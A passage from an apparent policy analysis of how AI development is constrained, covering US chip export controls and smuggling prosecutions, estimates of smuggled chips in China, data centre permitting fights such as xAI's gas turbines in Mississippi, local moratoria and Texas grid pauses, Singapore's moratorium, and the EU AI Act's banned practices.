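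The rule also restricts renting out computing power. Suppliers need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold equals the full power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until the middle of February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may lose access to American chips.

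Putting pressure on data centre operators is sensible, because an operator that wants next year's chips has a lot to lose. But the operator has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and a developer can spread its work over several unconnected providers. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what to show users of shops and social media. A chip that ranks videos can often train a language model too, and an inspector would struggle to tell from outside which it was doing. It is too early to know how much computing the rule will take away from Chinese developers.

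### Who has been prosecuted

Prosecutors have brought several cases, most of them since 2025. Many of the allegations remain unproven.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | $160 million of chips exported or meant for export | A trader and his company pleaded guilty in 2025 |
| New York and Virginia arrests | More than $30 million of mislabelled chips, which agents seized | Two men charged, late 2025 |
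| Tampa | Hundreds of chips sent to China through a supposed property company | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Los Angeles | Chips for China declared as bound for Malaysia or Singapore | Charges brought |
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, at least $510 million worth diverted | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
| California | More than $300 million of servers smuggled | A company owner arrested, October 2026 |
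| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers entered China | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |

KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that, according to federal prosecutors, the Houston defendant was the first person convicted in an AI chip diversion case. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of the chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. A judge was due to sentence him in February 2026. The scheme behind the Tampa charges began in 2023, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (2025). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports only an arrest and an accusation in the $300 million case. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes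 for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted 14 defendants across five American cases at the beginning of December. Those cases included guilty pleas, judgments and one court decision that excluded key evidence.

The largest case concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that assembles servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Wally Liaw, along with a sales manager in Taiwan and an outside contractor, Willy Sun. AP reported that, according to the indictment, they had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of these went on to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle and to obstruct justice. His sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw has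 pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and the manager is still at large. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

If the allegations are true, the individuals took most of the legal risk while the company booked the sales. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company provided 5% of what Super Micro earned over the two years. Super Micro says the conduct broke its policies, and it has cut ties with all three men. Its shares fell by more than 20% in premarket trading the day after the charges, and shareholders have sued. The company's heaviest penalties so far have probably come from investors rather than from a court or agency.

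The smugglers' profit is easier to estimate than in most of the earlier cases. In one example Epoch AI collected, chips that cost about $50 million sold in China for $103 million, and in another, $180 million worth sold for $230 million. One of the defendants faces a maximum fine of $1 million, which is small compared with these sums. The 20 years he could spend in prison are a more serious threat, but that threat only works on people American police can arrest, and the Super Micro manager lives in Taiwan. It also doesn't affect the buyers, who usually live in China.

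About a fifth of the shipments alleged in the indictment, by value, took place in the few weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for Southeast Asia, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. It quotes a message attributed to Liaw: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The hurry suggests that the sender did not expect the licence requirement to be easy to get round. The government dropped the rule that May and did not require licences for the region until November 2026, so the route stayed open for another year and a half. If the rule had taken effect, smugglers might have found another country, but doing so would have taken time and probably money.

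### How many chips got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number from both ends of the trade. On the export side, the researchers added up every alleged diversion in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.) They reduced this total for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then increased it for undetected smuggling. Their central guess was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The resulting estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

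On the Chinese side, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found by the volume each might handle, which gave 700,000. Their combined estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, and they are 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips in a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, extended that work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. These estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled the Chinese side of its estimate on it.

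Customs records provide separate evidence of possible chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

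The following table compares these quantities at the end of 2025. The last three rows are rough calculations from Epoch's percentages.

| Stock of AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Smuggled into China, central estimate | 0.66 million (0.29 to 1.6 million) |
| China's lawful imports and domestic chips | About 1.2 million |
| United States | About 16 million |
| World | About 22 million |

The central estimate is that smuggling increased China's stock of AI chips by about half. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would have outnumbered all other AI chips in China. Across the range, the United States would still have had about six to eleven times as many as China.

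It is harder to estimate how much China would have bought without the ban. In 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other restricted destinations had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept 15% to 20% of the world's stock, it would have had 3.3 to 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It had about 1.9 million, including smuggled chips. On these assumptions, the ban reduced China's stock by roughly half.

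This is only a rough estimate. American companies' spending has grown so fast since 2023 that China might have lost share anyway, in which case the ban had less effect. Epoch AI also find that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, which limits what they could have afforded. But China might have had bigger AI firms if it had had unrestricted access to the best chips.

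The calculation also leaves out rented chips, which may be its largest gap. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If that is roughly right, data centres abroad were planning to buy far more hardware to serve Chinese customers than anyone has accused smugglers of moving, and nearly all of this displacement was legal.

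Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, who was briefly running the company, expected the controls to have no effect on total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips. Nvidia therefore loses little by complying while chips are scarce. It still lobbied against the controls for years, presumably because it expects the shortage to end or worries about permanently losing China's developers to Huawei.

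### Did the ban slow Chinese developers?

Some Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Prices are better evidence, since developers may have reasons to exaggerate their difficulties. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that premium, or go without a warranty or repairs, if the ban didn't make chips scarce.

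A Chinese developer can still get good chips if it pays the premium. A well-funded company that wants a few thousand chips for an important training run can probably find them. Serving hundreds of millions of users takes far more chips, and the premium is much harder to afford at that scale.

The best Chinese models have mostly trailed the best American ones by months rather than years. Opponents of the controls think this shows that the policy failed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China, though he has a commercial interest in selling chips there. The small gap between models doesn't settle whether the controls failed, because a developer can follow published research, use a rival's model to help train its own, and rent computing abroad. Any of these would keep the gap in capability small while the gap in chips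 grew. Without the controls, there might also be no gap at all.

A second objection is that the ban gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Investors seem to agree. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China despite objections* (2025) reports that shares in Moore Threads, a chip designer founded by a former Nvidia executive, rose 500% when they began trading in Shanghai, and that shares in its competitor Cambricon had risen 144% in a year. Beijing's refusal to let in the H200 also makes more sense if its aim is now to build up Huawei rather than to get the most computing this year.

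So far Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. A data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's chips has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software tools for Chinese chips are buggy and poorly documented, so developers in China still prefer Western hardware for training when they can get it.

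The ban on chips gives Huawei customers, but the equipment controls keep it from making enough chips for them. Without the equipment controls, the ban would probably have helped Chinese chipmakers much more. If China learns to make its own equipment and memory, the objection that the ban helps Chinese chipmakers will become strong, and by then it will be too late for American companies to win the customers back. The evidence suggests that the ban held Chinese developers back from 2022 to 2026, though by less than one would expect from the rules alone.

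### An agency of modest size

BIS has several hundred employees to control exports of everything from machine tools to missile parts, and Congress gave it roughly $190 million for 2024. The orders in the Super Micro case were worth more than ten times that budget. BIS officers can't inspect a data centre in China without the Chinese government's consent, so the promises required of H200 buyers are hard to check.

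The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company and a large Nvidia customer, shows how slowly the agency can move. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. American officials began investigating in 2024. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the officials asked for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sell list the following month, after inspections of shipments were blocked. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has not been charged with a crime.

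On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American exports. This was 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and about two weeks after news broke that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China, an allegation China denies. The agency had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and had held off listing DeepSeek. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, complained that the listing had no effect because it omitted the clause that covers foreign-made chips, HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports. The new licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia should cover much of what the clause would have.

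Suppliers know far more than BIS about where their chips go, but they have a financial reason not to look too closely. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that at the hearing, on 3 December, the Nvidia CEO conceded that smugglers had got the company's chips into China and attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer". He said that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its products. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had controls fit for a company that makes video game chips.

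Chips that report their own location would reduce this dependence on suppliers. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require this of controlled chips. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 20 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 2,000 km away. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out Shenzhen. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may be busy, but inspectors would have a reason to visit if a chip's replies were always too slow.

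Regular checks of this kind would greatly raise the chance of detection and shorten the delay from years to perhaps days. They would not catch a Chinese developer using chips that stay in Malaysia, and people who wanted to cheat would try to tamper with the hardware. Nvidia is already introducing its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Nvidia's customers would have more reason to trust the company's software than a government's, but senators would have less reason to trust it.

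### A share of the forbidden sales

The terms of the H20 and H200 deals gave the US government, which enforces the controls, a financial interest in the trade. If the 25% tariff applied to all $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for one quarter, it raised about $600 million, three times what BIS spends in a year. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the H200s have to pass through the United States, where they are taxed as imports.

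A charge like this turns a ban into a tax. In the earlier model, a penalty that was certain but smaller than the gain had the same effect, but here the government has set the tax openly. The charge would make sense if each chip did moderate harm that money could compensate for. But BIS had justified the controls on grounds of military advantage, and a payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip any less useful to a foreign army. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave a different defence, that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry. That is a reasonable argument for permitting the sales, but it doesn't explain the charge.

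Some evidence suggests that the interest has affected how officials behave. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Huang confirmed to senators that he had given $25 million towards a new White House ballroom. The president owned Nvidia stock, which Huang said he hadn't known. After Huang resigned over the affair, the president assured Nvidia's board that it could safely bring him back. Democrats in Congress have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the Megaspeed investigation. None of this proves that anyone traded a licence for money, but it gives smugglers and suppliers reason to expect leniency from the government when sales are large.

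The November rule counts against the most cynical reading, because the same administration adopted it despite forecasts that it would cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at most helped to draft it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Senators have since authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not testify on 17 December.

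## Permits and moratoria for data centres

A developer that has its chips still needs a building for them and enough electricity to run them. One agency in Washington issues export licences, but a developer needs permission from several bodies to build. In the United States, a town or county decides on zoning, a state agency usually decides on air pollution, and a grid operator decides whether to connect the site. Few of these officials are trying to control AI, but they can still stop a developer from expanding, at least in their own area.

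Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has tested the air pollution rules twice. It has belonged to SpaceX since early 2026 and now calls itself SpaceXAI. The company wanted power for its two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, sooner than the grid could provide it, so it generated its own with gas turbines on trailers. The turbines for the first data centre, Colossus 1, stood in Memphis. Those for Colossus 2 stand about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

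### What the Clean Air Act required

The Clean Air Act forbids anyone to build a major source of air pollution without a permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sets out the details in its *Complaint* (2026) against xAI. Where the air meets federal standards, as it does around Southaven, Mississippi, a plant counts as major if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. Before building one, the owner has to show by modelling that the air will stay within the standards, commit to the best available pollution controls and give the public a chance to comment. The state runs this programme itself, under a plan that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved.

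The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. If the estimate is right, four turbines alone would have made the plant a major source.

The permit requirement covers only stationary sources. Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality told xAI in 2025 that it needed no permit because its turbines were "mobile" (attached to trailers) and "temporary" (to be run for less than 12 months). The department relied on a federal exemption for portable engines. The NAACP's lawyers say the exemption is meant for much smaller generators. They also point to the federal emission standard for gas turbines, under which a turbine that doesn't propel itself while working is stationary, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability".

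### Counting turbines from the air

In Memphis, xAI ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP said had no permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, paid for aerial and thermal photographs that showed most of the turbines running. BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits* reports that the law centre arranged another flight on 15 June 2025, after hearing claims that half the turbines were being removed, and found 26 still there, three of them new. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that the company later removed 20 turbines and obtained county permits for the other 15.

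By then xAI was preparing to do the same in Southaven on a larger scale. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) gives most of the following figures.

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | The state had told xAI that it needed no permit |
| December 2025 | 27 | xAI had added turbines without notifying the state |
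| May 2026 | 46 | The EPA had rejected the exemption, and the NAACP had sued |
| July 2026 | 69 | The Justice Department had asked a judge to dismiss the suit |

The first 27 of xAI's turbines could generate 495 megawatts (MW), roughly what 400,000 American homes use on average. Nobody can hide a plant of that size, and neighbours complained about its constant hum. Yet the state had no regular count of the turbines, because it had decided that xAI did not have to report new ones. When Mississippi Today asked in May whether there was any limit on the number, the state regulator said it was "evaluating the situation".

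A private group could hire an aircraft and see what was happening for a tiny fraction of what the turbines cost. Somebody was almost certain to notice them, but the agency that would normally open a case thought there was no breach.

### Washington on both sides

The EPA stated in January 2026 that turbines like xAI's are not exempt, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The turbines kept running. The NAACP sued in April under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law. In June the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the data centre mattered to national security because the Pentagon uses a version of Grok for intelligence and targeting.

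On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to let the Justice Department end the case. She wrote that Congress meant citizens to be able to sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the Act (Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026)). On 30 October she rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) adds that she had not yet decided whether to order the turbines off while the case continues. She has imposed no penalty, and on 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026)).

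The turbines are meanwhile being removed on a timetable that the state and xAI agreed on 30 July. Most must go by April 2027 and the last by 14 July 2027. If the appeal takes a year, all the turbines would be gone before the court could order them switched off, and it could only impose a fine.

### The company's case

xAI's defence is stronger than its critics usually admit. Before it started the turbines, it had a written opinion from the agency that runs the permit programme in Mississippi. The agency still thinks its opinion was correct, and pointed out after the October ruling that it is not a party to the case and that the order does not bind it. The Justice Department says that permitting was Mississippi's job and that Mississippi "decided no permit was required". A company ought to be able to rely on its regulator's answer to a direct question.

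The company also says it is quickly removing the trailers as its permanent plant comes into service, and spending millions of dollars on quieter equipment and sound walls. It has argued in court, so far without success, that the NAACP lacks standing and that citizen suits of this kind are unconstitutional.

But the state's opinion is a better excuse for the first 27 turbines than for the next 42. By the time xAI added those, more than doubling the plant, the EPA had taken the opposite view and the NAACP had given formal notice that it would sue. A cautious company would have waited for a court to settle the question. xAI presumably went ahead because it thought losing the case would hurt it less than waiting.

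### Did the state approve a breach?

In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board voted unanimously to let xAI install 41 permanent turbines totalling 1,200 MW. The permit covered new machines and not the trailer-mounted turbines already running, although E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* describes it as a permit for turbines already in use. Mississippi Public Broadcasting's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven* notes that regulators must approve a project that meets the pollution standards, so the board could not easily have refused the permit to punish xAI for starting early. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the board upheld the permit in November after a two-day hearing. The March decision did not authorise the earlier conduct, but it left xAI with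 about seven months of electricity that it might not otherwise have had.

Two other decisions look more like approval after the fact. In Memphis, the county licensed 15 of a group of turbines that had already been running. In July 2026, Mississippi let 13 of the Southaven turbines stay past the 12-month limit on which its own exemption depended, three of them for up to five months longer, because the permanent turbines were late. Like the ministers who kept provinces their officers had taken without orders, the state faced a situation that already existed and would have been awkward to undo.

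However, Mississippi had agreed in advance to what the company did. If the higher courts side with Judge Brown, the state will have disobeyed the rule as much as the company. Congress wrote the rule but left most of the enforcement to the states, and Mississippi interpreted it to allow a $20 billion investment that the state wanted.

### What waiting would have cost

The same state agency did find a breach in xAI's building work. The company had applied for the permits meant to keep construction runoff out of streams, but at a meeting in July 2026 the agency realised that work had already begun. About 30 acres were affected, and construction on the main site had apparently started around the beginning of the year. The maximum penalty is $25,000 a day. Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026) reports that the company has told investors to expect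 up to $6.1 million in total fines.

The main site is for a $20 billion data centre. If the capital costs 10% a year, each day the finished building stands idle costs about $5.5 million, so the whole fine is about equal to the cost of one day's delay. The Clean Air Act allows more, a little over $120,000 a day for a violation, but that is only about 2% of the daily cost of an idle building. Neither penalty comes close to meeting the deterrence condition, even if detection is certain.

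An early start also let xAI rent out computing capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent 300 MW at Colossus 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). The next phase of Colossus 2 will add at least 220,000 chips and more than 400 MW. The Clean Air Act has changed how xAI generates its power, since the permanent turbines must meet limits that the trailer-mounted ones escaped. The Act has not visibly slowed the growth of xAI's computing capacity, although a court order in the first months might have.

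Eagan, Minnesota, has sued a data centre company for running "temporary chillers" on trailers without local permits and ignoring orders to stop. Holzman reports in *Consider the Lobstermen Affected by New York’s Empire Wind* that the company is separately suing the city to overturn its moratorium on data centres.

### Texas closes the queue

Many developers would rather buy electricity from the grid, which means the grid's operator can delay them. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid, and told officials to approve no more connections until the audit was finished. The operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had requests for 474 gigawatts (GW), about 90% of them from data centres. The most electricity Texans had ever used at once was 91 GW. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid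 Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) puts the number of projects at more than 1,800.

Developers will never build most of the 474 GW. A company that has not chosen a site may apply for several and drop all but one, and a 2025 Texas law requires applicants to disclose whether they have done so. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much construction the pause is holding up. Abbott gave grid safety as his main reason, but he also complained that some data centres had not answered a compulsory survey on their water and power use, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The audit also covers water and power, along with ownership, tax breaks, noise and traffic.

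Most large projects had until 24 July to put up $50,000 per MW, or $25 million for a 500 MW site, for a place in ERCOT's first joint study of new connections. ERCOT then postponed the study, which was bad timing for serious applicants. Under the draft rules, a developer that withdraws must pay the utility's costs and gets back only 20% of the remaining deposit, although the state may soften these terms.

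The order probably does not reach the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, or sites that generate all their own power and never connect, as National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) pointed out within days. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advises developers in a hurry to consider options that avoid ERCOT. A rule that protects the grid may therefore lead to more private gas plants like the one in Southaven, which would put less strain on the shared electricity supply but pollute the air around a few sites. Equipment shortages limit how many such plants can be built, since buyers of some large turbines face waits of more than five years.

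ERCOT said in August that it aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). In November Governor Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approving and building data centres. She takes office in January. A governor can press the utility commission, whose members she appoints, but stopping construction on private land would probably need a new law. Developers that expected to wait a few months for an audit now have to consider a much longer stop, which gives those that can move to another state or build their own power plant more reason to do so.

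### Forty local votes

Voters across the country were also deciding whether to restrict data centres in their own towns on the day Hinojosa won. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures in ten states, using the tracking website Data Centers on the Ballot, and reported that 33 restrictive measures had passed by early the next morning. Later counts differ because they include different measures, but the overall result is the same. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), voters chose limits in 40 of the 41 measures on 3 November. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, which declined to require public hearings for large industrial projects.

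*The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) reports about 266,000 votes on 47 measures, with 77% in favour of restriction. The average was fewer than 6,000 votes per measure, so most of the places voting were small. About half of the measures were in Ohio, which has around 250 data centres.

Some towns banned data centres outright, while others paused them for 180 days or required public consent for each project. *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that a Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The most common approach was a cap on electrical demand, usually at 25 MW. At the number of chips per megawatt that xAI plans for Colossus 2, 25 MW could power about 14,000 advanced chips, which would suit many ordinary businesses but is far too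 few for a site that trains frontier models.

Local votes and opposition stopped some projects. Sunbury, an Ohio town of under 9,000 people, adopted a 25 MW cap with 78% support and blocked a $2 billion data centre that Amazon had planned to start in 2028. In Upper Sandusky, Smartland withdrew its zoning request for a $900 million centre after residents filled public meetings, before any vote was held (Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes an estimate from Data Center Resistance that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group opposes the industry and may have overstated the ratio, but even a much smaller one would suggest that companies expected the rules to harm them.

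The restrictions are weaker against projects that are further along, because state law often protects a developer that already has its approvals. Courts may also suspend a moratorium. In Missouri, companies linked to the developer Trent Overhue won an order against Benton County's moratorium in October. In November, a judge refused another of his companies a similar order against Springfield's moratorium because it had not shown irreparable harm (KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026)).

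Owners of existing data centres may gain from a moratorium. National Law Review expects approved sites to become more valuable and command higher rents as new ones become harder to build. A large developer that already has land and power can therefore easily tolerate a moratorium, while a newer rival has to pay more or look elsewhere.

Amazon has lost a site in Sunbury but has more than a year to find another before construction was due to begin. How much the vote reduces its capacity depends on whether it finds one in the next county, in another state or not at all. The American measures are too recent to show their effect on capacity, but an older moratorium in Asia gives some idea.

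### From Singapore to Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because it was short of land and power, and began approving a few again in 2022. The Malaysian state of Johor lies across a narrow strait, close enough that users in Singapore would rarely notice if a data centre were there instead. Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026) reports that Johor drew $35 billion of investment following the moratorium. Malaysia as a whole had about two dozen data centres in 2020. By 2025 it had 46 in operation and another 48 planned or under way, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*.

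Some builders did not move far. DayOne, a Singapore-based developer, obtained 15 billion ringgit in bank financing in 2025 for its expansion in Johor, and another 15 billion, about $3.7 billion, in October 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

Megawatts measure displacement better than the number of sites does, but most published figures are for planned capacity. The credit rating agency Fitch, whose figures appear in The Independent Singapore's *Singapore’s limited data centre capacity could drive more demand to Johor*, warns that much of the capacity companies have announced in the region has not been built. Gupta reports JPMorgan's estimates in *Malaysia’s data centre pipeline beats neighbours, but Singapore will keep premium status*.

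| | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity, according to Fitch | 207 MW | 2,486 MW |
| New or planned capacity, according to JPMorgan | About 200 MW | Nearly 13,000 MW |
| Cost of building 1 MW | $12 million | $7 million |

The two Malaysian totals are so far apart that they must count different things. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) cites a figure from the research firm Arizton of 6,000 MW for the pipeline across all of Southeast Asia.

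Singapore's moratorium can explain only part of the Malaysian boom, because Singapore could never have held all of it. Singapore's existing data centres have a capacity of about 1,400 MW. If it would have built as much again without the moratorium, then the moratorium accounts for a little over half of Malaysia's planned capacity on Fitch's figures and about a tenth on JPMorgan's. The rest would probably have gone to Malaysia anyway, because building there costs $5 million less per MW, a grid connection takes only about three years and the government offers large tax allowances. JPMorgan's analysts say that Malaysia's appeal now goes well beyond taking Singapore's overflow.

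The moratorium may still have mattered more than this arithmetic suggests, because it gave developers a reason to try Johor when few had. Once some had found land, contractors and power there, others could follow more easily. Singapore has also restricted building ever since. It awarded only 200 MW in its latest round, far less than companies had asked for, and its rents are more than double those in Sydney or northern Virginia. The moratorium kept new data centres out of Singapore, as its government wanted, but it very probably did not reduce the region's computing power, and may have increased it by sending developers somewhere cheaper.

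Malaysia's first protests against a data centre took place in Johor in 2026. The state had already banned two types of data centre that can use as much as 50 million litres of water a day. New projects there must show where their electricity will come from, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). The national government has gone further, but in a way that helps AI developers. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that for about two years the government had been turning away data centres that were not for AI. The American licence that chip suppliers have needed since November is now more likely to slow AI in Johor than Malaysia's own restrictions are.

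### Rules made for other reasons

Officials and voters adopted nearly all of these rules to keep electricity bills down, protect water supplies, and limit noise and air pollution. Jamil Davis, an organiser who knocked on doors in Florida before the November vote, told Capital B that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Hardly any of the measures distinguish data centres that train frontier models from those that store personal photos. So the continued improvement of AI models is not a fair reason to call the measures failures.

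Permits and moratoria make data centre capacity more expensive and slower to build. The property consultancy JLL estimates that 57% of data centre projects worldwide were at least three months late in 2025, with causes including residents' objections, grid connections and scarce equipment. Three months could matter to a developer whose American rivals are only a few months ahead or behind. But a delay in one place holds back the companies building there, while others can carry on.

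A developer that one town turns away can try the next, but moving gets harder as more places restrict building. If several large states turned it away, it would have to compete for fewer sites, grid connections and turbines. By Slade and colleagues' count, six of the governors who won in November supported moratoria. Even so, a developer could address most of the voters' complaints by paying for its own power lines, recycling its water and choosing a site far from houses. It could then fill the building with as many chips as it could buy and train any model it liked on them.

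## European bans on AI uses and services

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans several uses of AI and puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Officials have had most of their powers to enforce it only since August 2026, so most of the evidence on how companies respond to European bans comes from older laws on privacy and online platforms. Other regions rely on older laws too. Sun (2026), in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*, finds that privacy, data protection and cyber law dominate AI enforcement worldwide.

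### What the AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the Act originally banned eight practices, which became illegal in February 2025. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists them:

- manipulating people with deceptive or subliminal techniques
- exploiting people's age or disability, for example with a toy that encourages a child to do something harmful
- scoring people on unrelated personal data, such as using their social media behaviour to judge whether they will commit welfare fraud
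- predicting from someone's personal characteristics alone whether they will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build a facial recognition database
- detecting emotions at work or in school
- inferring someone's political opinions or sexual orientation from their face
- identifying people in public in real time for the police, except in cases such as a terrorist threat

The ban on manipulation applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is likely to, and employers may still use emotion detection for medical or safety reasons.

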